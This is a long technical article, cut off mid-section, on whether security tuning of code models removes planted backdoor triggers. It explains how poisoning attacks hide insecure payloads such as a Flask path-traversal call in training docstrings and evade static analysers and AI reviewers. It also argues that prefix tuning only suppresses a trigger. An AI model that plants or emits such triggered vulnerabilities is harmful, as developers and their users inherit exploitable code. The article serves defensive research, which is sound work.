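# Can security tuning of code models remove planted triggers for insecure code?

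## Planted triggers and the hope that security tuning removes them

Security tuning is further training meant to make a code model (a language model that completes or writes program code) produce fewer security flaws. Its best-known methods, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), were designed for ordinary models, which write insecure code because they learned from insecure code. In a poisoned model, an attacker has altered the training data or the weights so that the model writes normal code until a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the prompt. The model then writes a vulnerability the attacker chose, the payload. If security tuning also removed this planted behavior, anyone who builds on a model from a public source could use it as protection without knowing whether the model was poisoned.

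### Insecure code without an attacker

A code model works one token at a time, a token being a symbol or a fragment of a word. It takes a prompt, such as an unfinished file, computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, the paper that introduced SVEN, write the probability of a whole program as the product of these steps:

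P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

That product contains no term for security. Training raises the probability of whatever code programmers have published, and much of it is unsafe. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran static analysers (tools that look for vulnerabilities in code without running it) on a public collection of Python files. The tools flagged 42,753 vulnerabilities in 26,147 files. A model that imitates such code will reproduce some of its flaws. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model that He and Vechev started from wrote secure code only 59.1% of the time on their security-sensitive prompts.

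Newer models are far better programmers, but they still write insecure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mention security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent's code both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of them.

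Surrounding code also affects how secure a model's code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill the same gap in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. When asked afterwards to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Because a model that nobody has attacked can still write less secure code in some contexts than in others, such a difference does not by itself prove that someone planted a trigger.

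### What the attacker adds

Consider a small web application built on Flask, a Python framework, with a function that sends users the file they ask for. Lee and colleagues use this case to illustrate poisoning. The developer has typed the opening lines, and the model has to supply the last one. Two candidates are:

```python
return send_from_directory(data_dir, filename)   # safe
return send_file(data_dir + filename)            # unsafe
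```

The first call checks that the requested file is inside the named directory. The second appends the user's text to a path and opens the result, so a crafted file name can reach outside the download folder and fetch a private file. Programmers call this path traversal, and it is CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard numbered list of software weakness types. Both lines handle legitimate requests correctly, so a developer who tries the function once or twice won't notice the flaw.

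An unpoisoned model mostly suggests the safe call. So does a poisoned one, until the trigger is present.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) opened this line of work in *You Autocomplete Me* by planting weak cryptographic choices: the ECB encryption mode, the obsolete SSLv3 protocol, and too few iterations when turning a password into a key. They distinguished data poisoning, where the attacker can only add files to the public repositories that a model's makers collect, from model poisoning, where the attacker retrains the model and distributes the altered weights.

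In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) planted whole insecure calls for four types of weakness, including the Flask path traversal, and compared three ways of planting them. The earlier approach, which they call SIMPLE, puts the insecure code openly into training files. COVERT puts it into docstrings, the descriptive text inside Python functions that static analysers usually skip. The TrojanPuzzle attack also hides the code in docstrings but leaves out part of the payload, which the model later fills in from words in the developer's own file. In the main experiment, 160 of the 80,000 training files (0.2%) were poisoned, and halving that share made little difference to the attacks' success.

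*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that plants insecure code disguised so that static analysers and AI reviewers tend to pass it as clean.

### Ordinary contexts and rare strings

An attacker who poisons a code model normally cannot control what the victim types. Schuster and colleagues therefore concluded that the trigger has to be something already present where developers make security decisions. In the main path traversal trial of Aghakhani and colleagues, the trigger is a Flask function that is about to send a file. Every developer who writes a download page sets it off without typing a secret phrase.

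Other triggers are rare strings. In a variant of the same trial, the payload was meant for files with one developer's author line, and the poison included secure examples without that line. Schuster and colleagues also aimed an attack at a single software project, which they identified by a pattern of comment lines at the top of its files. About 0.1% of files elsewhere have the same pattern. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a poisoning setting, in which the payload fires in an ordinary task context, from a backdoor setting, in which the prompt must also contain an explicit trigger. For simplicity, the paper mostly calls both "poisoning attacks", and "poisoned model" here also covers both.

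Some triggers fall between the two. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses the code's formatting style as its trigger, which is common but unrelated to the task. The test model in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) writes secure code in a 2024 condition and insecure code in a 2025 condition.

The type of trigger probably matters a great deal for tuning. Anyone who collects examples of safe file handling in Flask will include the ordinary-context trigger without intending to, but no security dataset will contain a stranger's author line.

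### What the studies count

The attack success rate is the share of outputs on triggered prompts that contain the targeted vulnerability. Aghakhani and colleagues report a more lenient measure, attack@k, which is the share of 40 unseen prompts for which at least one of the first k suggestions contains the payload. In the path traversal trial, attack@10 peaked at 80% (32 prompts) for SIMPLE and COVERT and at 55% (22 prompts) for TrojanPuzzle. These are shares of prompts, so the share of suggestions that were insecure may be lower. Before any poisoning, the same base model produced a path traversal within ten tries on 12.5% of the prompts (five). A repaired model should therefore be compared with an unpoisoned model on the same prompts, rather than with zero.

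The security rate is the share of outputs that a checker finds free of the tested vulnerabilities, and here the denominator can reverse a result. Lee and colleagues define three rates:

- compilation rate = programs that compile ÷ programs generated
- secure rate = programs that compile and pass the checks ÷ programs that compile
- overall secure rate = programs that compile and pass the checks ÷ programs generated

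The third, the overall secure rate, is the product of the first two. The one-billion-parameter CodeGen2 model looks safer than the 16-billion-parameter version on the secure rate (89.66% against 77.49%) but less safe on the overall secure rate (53.50% against 67.28%), because its code so often failed to compile. Any security rate also misses whatever its checker misses, so a CodeBreaker payload that evades the analyser counts as secure code.

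A separate measure, pass@k, tracks whether a model writes working code. It is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes a task's unit tests. If n programs are sampled and c of them pass, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A common test set is HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems. HumanEval scores are nearly useless for spotting poison. The CodeGen model that Lee and colleagues poisoned had a pass@1 of 26.01%, against 25.98% for the clean original.

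A program also has to be both secure and functional. Wu and colleagues point out that a program that implements nothing passes every security test. The secure-and-functional rate excludes such programs by measuring the share of all outputs that pass the unit tests and show no vulnerability.

### Why one set of prompts is not enough

A study of a poisoned model needs results both with and without the trigger. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), on models that describe code, pairs the attack success rate with a false trigger rate, the percentage of clean samples that set off the planted behaviour anyway. The results of Yan, Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for the pair. They planted a cross-site scripting flaw (CWE-79, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser) behind three different triggers, and counted insecure suggestions among 400 outputs with the trigger and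 400 without it. These are their counts for the version of CodeBreaker built to evade static analysers, after one and three passes over the poisoned training set:

| Trigger | With trigger, pass 1 | Without, pass 1 | With trigger, pass 3 | Without, pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed comment | 178 | 2 | 123 | 0 |
| An unrelated import line | 173 | 73 | 153 | 15 |
| The usual Flask import line | 157 | 32 | 113 | 10 |

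When the trigger was an unrelated import line, the payload at first appeared in 73 outputs from clean prompts and 173 from triggered ones. Two more training passes, neither intended to repair the model, reduced these counts to 15 and 153. Someone who measured only clean prompts would have reported a fivefold improvement, although the model was still thoroughly poisoned.

Poisoning can also make a model look safer than it did before. In one of the targeted attacks by Schuster and colleagues, the model's confidence in the insecure ECB mode rose from 2.4% to 100% inside the targeted project. In other projects it fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, because the attackers had included secure examples to confine the payload to its target. The poisoned model would therefore have scored better than the original on a security test that used ordinary files.

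Testing only with triggered prompts can make tuning appear to weaken a trigger when it has not. Suppose tuning lowers the share of insecure outputs from 90% to 70% with the trigger and from 30% to 10% without it. The attack success rate drops by 20 points, but the trigger still adds 60 points, as it did before, because tuning reduced insecure outputs equally with and without it. *Poison with Style* reports this gap between the triggered and untriggered rates, which reached 93.4 points for CWE-20, improper input validation.

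### The appeal of tuning, and three possible outcomes

Most other defences require something the defender is unlikely to have. Aghakhani and colleagues note that a defender who knew the trigger or the payload could find the poisoned files with a simple text search. But the attacker does not publish either, and a person who downloads finished weights may never see the training files. Yan, Arora and colleagues built a scanner that does not need the trigger, though the user must name the vulnerability classes to look for and supply suitable prompts for each.

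Security tuning needs only the model and a fairly small set of secure code examples. He and Vechev trained SVEN on about 1,600 programs and raised the share of CodeGen's output that was secure from 59.1% to 92.3%. Neither SVEN nor SafeCoder, which retrains the model's weights, requires knowledge of a trigger. Tuning might work against planted triggers because the payload is an ordinary vulnerability. If training makes a model prefer `send_from_directory` strongly enough, the model might still use it when the prompt contains a phrase planted to elicit the insecure alternative.

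That argument covers only payloads that are security flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues mention a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and a security objective does not penalize that preference.

Even for a true vulnerability, tuning a poisoned model can lead to removal, suppression or no effect. Removal means the model no longer links the trigger to the payload. In the Flask example, the model then writes the unsafe call in the download function no more often with the trigger than without it, and only a new attack could change that. Suppression means the payload stops appearing in tests but the link survives, so someone can bring the behaviour back without planting it again, perhaps by rewording the prompt or training the model a little further on unrelated code. No effect means the trigger works as well as before, even though the model may well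 write secure code much more often on ordinary prompts.

If security tuning had no effect on the backdoor, testing the model with the trigger will show it. Removal is harder to distinguish from suppression, because both give the same low attack success rate in that test. To show removal, an experimenter has to try to revive the payload and fail, and that failure is stronger evidence the more determined the attempts were. SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the model with a small set of added vectors, so anyone who detaches the vectors gets the original poisoned model back.

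## How SVEN steers a model without changing its weights

SVEN is a small add-on for controlling a code model that somebody else has already trained. Retraining a large model is expensive and good examples of vulnerabilities are scarce, so He and Vechev designed SVEN to learn from little data and leave the model's weights unchanged. Alongside the prompt, the user picks a property c, either *sec* (secure) or *vul* (vulnerable), and the model generates code from P(x | c), the probability of a program x given that property.

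### Pairs of functions from security fixes

The training data comes from GitHub commits that fix vulnerabilities. Each fix supplies a pair of examples, with the function labelled vulnerable before the fix and secure after it.

Existing collections of such commits were noisy. One relied on keywords in commit messages, and so listed a commit that only changed a directory name as a path traversal fix. He and Vechev inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs covering nine CWEs. Four of these, found mostly in the Python examples, are SQL injection, operating-system command injection, path traversal (57 pairs) and cross-site scripting. The other five are memory and arithmetic errors in C and C++.

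Inspecting the training data by hand seems to have helped. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked 50 of the functions labelled vulnerable and judged 94% of the labels correct, compared with 25% to 60% for datasets with automatic labels. When He and Vechev trained on about 19 times as many pairs without inspecting them, the generated code was less secure and worked less often.

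Most of a function stays the same when it is repaired, and only the changed part determines whether it is secure. SVEN therefore uses a mask, a list that gives each token a 1 if the fix changed it and a 0 if not. The mask marks changed characters in secure functions but whole changed lines in vulnerable ones, because many fixes only add code, such as a call that neutralizes user input. For those fixes, a character-by-character comparison would mark nothing in the vulnerable version, leaving too little to train on.

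Suppose a commit repaired the Flask download function by replacing `return send_file(data_dir + filename)` with `return send_from_directory(data_dir, filename)`. In the vulnerable version, the whole `send_file` line gets 1s. In the secure version, only the changed parts get 1s, roughly `from_directory` and the comma. The function's name and the line that reads the file name from the request get 0s in both versions.

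### Two prefixes

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, stores internal vectors for every token it has processed. It computes each new token using a weighted average of these vectors, a step called attention. The store normally starts empty, but SVEN starts it with a prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors in the same form, which can influence every later token. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced the technique and found that training vectors only at the model's input worked much worse than training them at every layer.

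SVEN has one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, each is eight positions long and adds about 0.1% to the parameter count. Training produces both prefixes together in about an hour, but they work separately, so a user attaches one and can discard the other. He and Vechev also tried using a comment stating that the following code is secure instead of a prefix, but it gave them no control over security.

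### Three loss terms

Training adjusts only the prefix vectors to minimize a sum of three penalties. P_c(xₜ) is the probability of token xₜ, given the tokens before it, with the prefix for property c attached. P_c′ is the same probability with the opposite prefix, and P₀ is the original model's probability with no prefix. The token's mask value is mₜ.

The language-modelling loss makes each prefix produce its own kind of code where the fix changed something:

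L_LM = −Σₜ mₜ · log P_c(xₜ)

The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same tokens:

L_CT = −Σₜ mₜ · log [ P_c(xₜ) / (P_c(xₜ) + P_c′(xₜ)) ]

After the model has written `return send_` in the secure Flask function, it must continue with `from_directory` or `file`, each treated here as a single token. If the secure prefix gives `from_directory` a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2, that token adds −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to L_LM and −log(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.29 to L_CT. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, both terms fall to about 0.11.

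The contrastive loss alone would not be enough, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same loss of 0.29, even though the secure prefix would then produce the safe call only 6% of the time.

On the vulnerable version of the function, the labels swap. L_LM trains the vulnerable prefix to write `send_file`, and L_CT lowers the probability of `send_file` under the secure prefix relative to the vulnerable one. The secure prefix therefore learns directly from insecure code. This is the most promising part of the method for a poisoned model, because `send_file` is the payload. But the training function contains the payload in an ordinary setting, without any rare string an attacker may have chosen as a trigger.

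The last term holds behaviour steady everywhere else:

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL(P_c ‖ P₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they match. In the Flask function, the KL term penalizes a prefix for altering the model's predictions for the function name or the line that reads the request, in order to keep the model writing working code. If the model is poisoned, however, P₀ is the poisoned model's distribution, so the term trains the prefix to preserve that model's predictions on all unchanged code. This does little harm as long as the training functions contain no trigger, but the term does not train the prefix to change the poisoned model's predictions outside the marked tokens.

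The total loss is L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, He and Vechev set w_CT to 4 and w_KL to 1.6. A larger w_CT made the generated code less likely to work, and a larger w_KL kept the prefixed model so close to the original that its code was less secure.

### The 2023 results

The CodeGen models in these tests are small and weak by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. He and Vechev used 18 test prompts, each aimed at one of the nine CWEs. They sampled 25 completions per prompt, dropped duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL. Their security rate is the share of the remaining programs that passed, averaged over ten runs. The secure prefix raised this rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%.

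The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are secure programs out of remaining programs for five of them:

| Task | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a requested file (CWE-22) | 19.9 of 21.8 | 24.2 of 24.2 | 6.1 of 21.7 |
| Return an image from a folder (CWE-22) | 7.4 of 11.4 | 9.1 of 10.2 | 1.2 of 10.4 |
| Store a user's message (CWE-89) | 11.1 of 11.5 | 21.3 of 21.3 | 0 of 15.6 |
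| Run a command to get user information (CWE-78) | 1.8 of 22.1 | 19.0 of 20.3 | 1.8 of 23.3 |
| Allocate and fill a C structure (CWE-476) | 0 of 22.9 | 11.0 of 23.1 | 0 of 23.5 |

In the command task, the original model wrote insecure code more than nine times out of ten, and the secure prefix reversed that. So a prefix can overcome a strong tendency toward insecure code, which a defender would need it to do when a trigger is present. But it doesn't always work. About half of the programs in the last row were still insecure, and in one use-after-free task the secure prefix lowered the share of secure programs by 11.3 percentage points.

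Dropping duplicates also changes what the rates measure. In the image task, nearly 14 of the original model's 25 completions were repeats. If most of those repeated one unsafe line, a developer would see that line much more often than the security rate suggests.

An attacker can target weaknesses outside the nine in SVEN's training data. The secure prefix raised the security rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on 12 prompts for four other CWEs, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on 17 prompts for 13 more. One weakness it reduced was unsafe loading of YAML files (CWE-502), which Aghakhani and colleagues used as a payload. The prefix made the safe function, `yaml.safe_load`, more likely, although no code in the training set calls it. He and Vechev attribute this to other functions in the set whose names begin with `safe_`.

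They also varied one SQL injection prompt in 16 ways, including adding an author's name to the file, and the secure prefix kept the security rate at 100% throughout. This is mildly encouraging because an author line can serve as a trigger, but that model had no planted trigger. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) later found in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that broader rewording causes serious problems for SVEN.

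### What frozen weights mean for a planted trigger

Because SVEN never changes a weight, it can suppress a planted behaviour but cannot remove it, however well it scores.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does inside a single attention layer. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output at a given position becomes

t′ = a · b + (1 − a) · t

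Here t is the output the frozen model would have produced, b is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix, and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The prefix shrinks the original output and adds a bias. For the same layer inputs, it cannot change how the remaining attention divides among the prompt's tokens. If a poisoned model gives 40% of its attention to the trigger and 10% to the file name, a prefix that takes half of all attention reduces these shares to 20% and 5%, so the trigger still gets four times as much attention as the file name.

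Their experiments on tiny transformers are consistent with this. A model that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning, but 0% with a prefix. When a model had learned four tasks and the prompt didn't indicate which one to perform, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. Prefixes were good at eliciting skills the model already had. A poisoned model usually still has the skill a defender wants, since it writes the safe Flask call whenever the trigger is absent.

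A prefix might interfere with a trigger in ways the single-layer formula does not capture. Petrov and colleagues note that the bias from one layer can alter attention in the next, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change attention patterns substantially in deep models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of prefixes on large models to a different weakness, which is that the prefix competes with the input for attention and can lose its influence when the input is long. SVEN's eight prefix positions were trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, and real source files are often longer. It is hard to say whether this would favour the trigger, because a short trigger in a long file also loses attention.

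A prefix can outweigh a trigger without removing it. Suppose a poisoned model chooses only between the two Flask calls, and on an ordinary prompt the odds are nine to one in favour of the safe one. The trigger multiplies the odds of the unsafe call by 81, making them nine to one in favour of the unsafe one. A prefix that multiplies the odds of the safe call by ten on every prompt raises the probability of that call from 90% to 98.9% without the trigger and from 10% to 52.6% with it. If the prefix multiplied the odds by 100 instead, the probability with the trigger would be 91.7%, and a tester might well conclude that the backdoor was gone, even though the trigger would still multiply the odds of the unsafe call by 81. Real networks need not combine the two influences this neatly, but while the weights are frozen, a prefix can only counteract the trigger's influence.

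Experiments on text classifiers show that planted triggers can survive tuning when the original weights stay fixed. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned a LLaMA model so that a fixed sentence in a film review switched the model's verdict, then tuned it on clean reviews. The trigger still worked on close to 100% of test reviews after tuning with each of four methods that train only a few added parameters, compared with 14.19% after full fine-tuning.

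For another model, RoBERTa, the average was 90.43% with trained vectors at the input but 58.83% with P-tuning v2, which like SVEN places vectors at every layer. That partial effect came from ordinary training on reviews. SVEN could do better because its contrastive loss directly penalizes insecure code.

He and Vechev present the detachable prefix as an advantage, and it is one for a model that hasn't been poisoned. But if the model is poisoned, a company that copies the weights to a new server without the prefix file has deployed the attacker's model. The company also can't reuse the prefix on a model with a different architecture.

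### One set of weights, two behaviours

The vulnerable prefix was meant for testing how badly a model can behave, but it is also relevant to poisoned models because it shows that the same weights can hold both a secure and an insecure way of writing the same function. In the message-storing task, the CodeGen model, with its weights unchanged, wrote only safe SQL with the secure prefix attached and only injectable SQL with the vulnerable one.

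Later work found signs of a distinction between secure and vulnerable code inside other models. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) used simple classifiers on models' activations to separate the two, then steered generation toward either one. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a single direction in a model's activations along which secure code tends to score high and insecure tokens low.

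A high security rate with the secure prefix attached is therefore poor evidence that the insecure behaviour is gone. Swapping that prefix for the vulnerable one, which changes only eight positions of vectors, lowered the CodeGen model's score from 92.3% to 36.8%. He and Vechev warn that a malicious user could build the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute it. A routine security test could expose such a model, because it would be less secure on ordinary prompts too, but the same test would probably miss a trigger.

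He and Vechev used SVEN's secure and vulnerable prefixes one at a time, so they never tested opposing influences together. In a poisoned model hardened with SVEN, the secure prefix and the trigger act on the same prompt. Lee and colleagues later tested this case by attaching SVEN to a poisoned model and keeping the model's own weights frozen.

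## How SafeCoder and its successors retrain the model

SafeCoder trains the model's weights instead of adding a prefix, so in principle it could remove a planted trigger. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an addition to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a text-completing model to follow requests. SafeCoder mixes security examples into that stage, so that one training run makes the model both more useful and more secure.

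### Training on general and security examples together

Each security example consists of an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program that does the same job. In one example, from a real fix on GitHub, the instruction is to write a Python function that generates an RSA key. The secure program makes the key 2,048 bits long and the vulnerable one makes it 1,024, which is too short (CWE-326). He and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions and told it to leave out anything about security. The model therefore learns to choose the longer key even when the request doesn't mention security.

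As in SVEN, a mask marks the tokens that the fix changed, about 9% of those in the newly collected programs.

The general examples are ordinary requests with good answers: 33,000 programming tasks for coding models, or 18,000 chatbot conversations for general-purpose ones. Training draws examples at random from the combined set, and the loss depends on which kind comes up. Write P for the probability the model gives a token, based on the instruction and the tokens before it. For a general example with answer tokens oₜ, the loss is

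L_std = −Σₜ log P(oₜ)

For a security example with secure tokens sₜ, vulnerable tokens vₜ and masks mₜ and nₜ, it is the sum of

L_sec = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(sₜ)

L_vul = −Σₜ nₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ))

L_sec rewards the tokens that make the code secure. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss that penalizes the tokens that make the code vulnerable. It is near zero when the model gives such a token little probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches one. It serves the same purpose as SVEN's contrastive loss but doesn't need an insecure version of the model for comparison.

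SafeCoder also drops SVEN's KL term and relies on the general examples to keep the model's code working. This should help with a poisoned model, because the loss no longer trains the new model to reproduce the poisoned one's predictions.

The security examples are spread unevenly across weaknesses and languages. The newly collected set has 41 JavaScript examples of cross-site scripting but only one example of CWE-732, unsafe file permissions. SafeCoder treats each combination of weakness and language as a class and copies examples at random until every class has at least k of them, where k is 20 for coding models and 40 for general-purpose ones. In repeated runs on a one-billion-parameter model, this oversampling raised the average security rate and made it vary less, though values of k above 20 added little.

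### One update in the Flask example

The download function again serves as an example, with `from_directory` and `file` each treated as a single token. If the model gives `from_directory` a probability of 0.6 after `return send_`, `file` 0.3 and everything else 0.1, the safe token `from_directory` adds −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to L_sec, and the unsafe token `file` adds −log(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.36 to L_vul.

A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one. The gradients of the two losses push the scores in these directions, with "everything else" treated as one token:

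| Next token | Push from L_sec | Push from L_vul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `from_directory` | +0.40 | +0.26 | +0.66 |
| `file` | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Everything else | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

If an update added these totals directly to the scores, the probability of the safe call would rise from 60% to about 82%, and that of the unsafe call would fall from 30% to about 12%. Real updates change the weights in much smaller steps, each combining 16 examples, so a shift of that size takes many updates.

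L_sec lowers the probability of the unsafe call even without L_vul, since raising one token's probability lowers others. Adding L_vul doubles the downward push on the unsafe token's score. The push from each loss equals the probability the model currently gives that token, so training has the most effect where the model is most likely to write the vulnerability.

That is a problem if the model is poisoned. Suppose the model chooses only between the two calls, and writes `send_file` 10% of the time on ordinary prompts and 90% of the time with the trigger. A training example with the trigger would push nine times as hard against `send_file` as one without it. But SafeCoder's examples will contain the trigger only if the trigger is a common coding context.

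### The data and the 2024 results

He and colleagues began with more than 145 million GitHub commits. Filters based on keywords and the size of the change left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the repositories and confirmed 1,211 vulnerability fixes. After rebalancing and cleaning, the set had 465 examples covering 23 CWEs and six languages (counting C and C++ as one). Path traversal accounts for 36 examples, including 11 in Python. Another 66 concern unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), a category that includes the YAML payload and was missing from SVEN's training data. He and colleagues added SVEN's 803 pairs, for a total of 1,268 examples and 25 CWEs, and set aside a tenth for validation.

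The SafeCoder paper tested six models on 60 prompts, sampling 100 programs per prompt. The security rate below is the share of programs that CodeQL found free of the targeted weakness, excluding programs that did not parse or compile. "General tuning" means the same instruction tuning without the security examples.

| Model | Security rate, original | Security rate, general tuning | Security rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, general tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
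|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Adding the security examples lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by between 0.9 and 2.7 points across all six models. He and colleagues describe this as nearly free security, but results are much less favourable in later tests that check the same programs for both security and function.

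Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered the security rate from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2. The range of the training data mattered more. Training on SVEN's pairs alone gave security rates of 74.1% and 69.2%, respectively.

SafeCoder did little to reduce weaknesses outside its training set. On 15 prompts for these, Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but the other three models tested gained at most about a point, and one of them lost four. If an attacker chose a payload outside the 25 CWEs, SafeCoder would probably do little to counter it, with or without a trigger.

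### Why retraining could remove a trigger

Within a single layer, a prefix cannot reduce the attention the trigger receives relative to the rest of the prompt, but retraining can, because it changes the matrices that compute attention. The model could then treat the trigger like any other comment or import line. Retraining could also change later layers so that the trigger no longer raises the probability of `send_file`. Either change would remove the link between the trigger and `send_file`, and there would be no add-on to detach.

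SafeCoder's losses depend only on the model's predictions for the training examples. A model that writes the safe call in all of those examples, but still writes the payload whenever the trigger appears, can therefore have as low a loss as a model with no trigger.

The amount of retraining also varies. He et al. updated every weight in the models with up to three billion parameters. For the seven-billion-parameter models, they used LoRA, a less resource-intensive technique that freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additions to them. These additions can also change attention, but they are as easy to detach as a prefix until someone merges them into the weights.

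SafeCoder's general examples might weaken a trigger even without its security examples, because training on them amounts to clean fine-tuning (further training on ordinary data believed free of poison). If SafeCoder did weaken a trigger, researchers would need to compare the result with a second copy of the poisoned model, trained only on the general examples, to tell whether the security examples contributed.

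SafeCoder is also an awkward fit for the most likely use. People usually download models that have already been instruction-tuned, and He and colleagues leave those to future work.

### Synthetic examples instead of GitHub fixes

Searching 145 million commits yielded only 465 examples, and many later methods have a language model write the training code instead. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions of weaknesses from the CWE catalogue and asked for vulnerable programs, then for repairs. They kept a program only if CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, gave the same result for it. This produced 856 pairs covering 25 CWEs, which they used for training with SafeCoder's losses.

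They also built a set of 15,600 secure programs covering 44 CWEs. Training on this set uses an ordinary likelihood objective, which rewards secure code but does not explicitly penalize vulnerable code.

Training on the larger, secure-only set worked better than training on the pairs. On 93 prompts covering 44 CWEs, CodeQL passed 47.6% of the original CodeLlama-7B's programs, 60.6% after SafeCoder, 64.4% after training on the pairs and 69.8% after training on the secure programs. When Li and colleagues cut the secure-only set to about the size of the paired one, the two sets worked about equally well on all four models tested. This suggests the unlikelihood loss is less important than SafeCoder's results imply, though the two sets also contained different programs.

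### Preferring secure code to vulnerable code

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and trains it to make one more likely than the other. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, apply it to models that have already finished their other training, which suits a downloaded model better than SafeCoder does. A language model first invents programming tasks that are likely to provoke a given weakness. The model under repair attempts them, a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers, and the same model then repairs its own code. With x as the task, y⁺ as the preferred program and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

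L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log P(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log P(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and |y| is the length of a program in tokens. β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred program's score should exceed the other's.

On the risky tasks, ProSec rewards the repaired program and penalizes the vulnerable one. On ordinary tasks, it rewards the model's normal answer and penalizes the repaired program, so that the model does not learn to add unneeded security checks. Like SVEN's KL term, this second part keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In tests covering 38 combinations of language and CWE, ProSec lowered the vulnerable share of all programs generated by CodeLlama-7B-Instruct from 52.0% to 26.0%. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model on SafeCoder's data, the share was 40.3%.

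ProSec has an advantage over SafeCoder in repairing a poisoned model because it gets its vulnerable programs from that model. If one of ProSec's invented tasks happens to set off an ordinary-context trigger and the analyser recognizes the payload, ProSec uses the payload as the rejected answer in training.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) combines preference training with SafeCoder's masks. It compares the secure and insecure programs in each pair only on the tokens that differ, and adds a likelihood loss on the secure program's other tokens. Without that loss, models learned to produce garbled code that the analysers did not flag. The method reduced security issues by 19% to 40% on four benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the training data, which consist of 9,987 Python pairs covering 431 CWEs. This breadth leaves fewer payloads outside the training set, but the labels are imperfect. Analysers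 still found problems in 12.7% of the examples after GPT-4o had revised the secure programs.

### Rewards for the model's own code

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to reason through written security rules before it answers. The reinforcement learning stage then gives a reward of 1 for code that an analyser finds secure, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals earn less than secure code because the model had otherwise learned that writing no code is always safe. Separate tasks reward code that passes its tests. The security prompts come from vulnerable Python code covering 90 CWEs.

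Each answer's influence on the update depends on how its reward r compares with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

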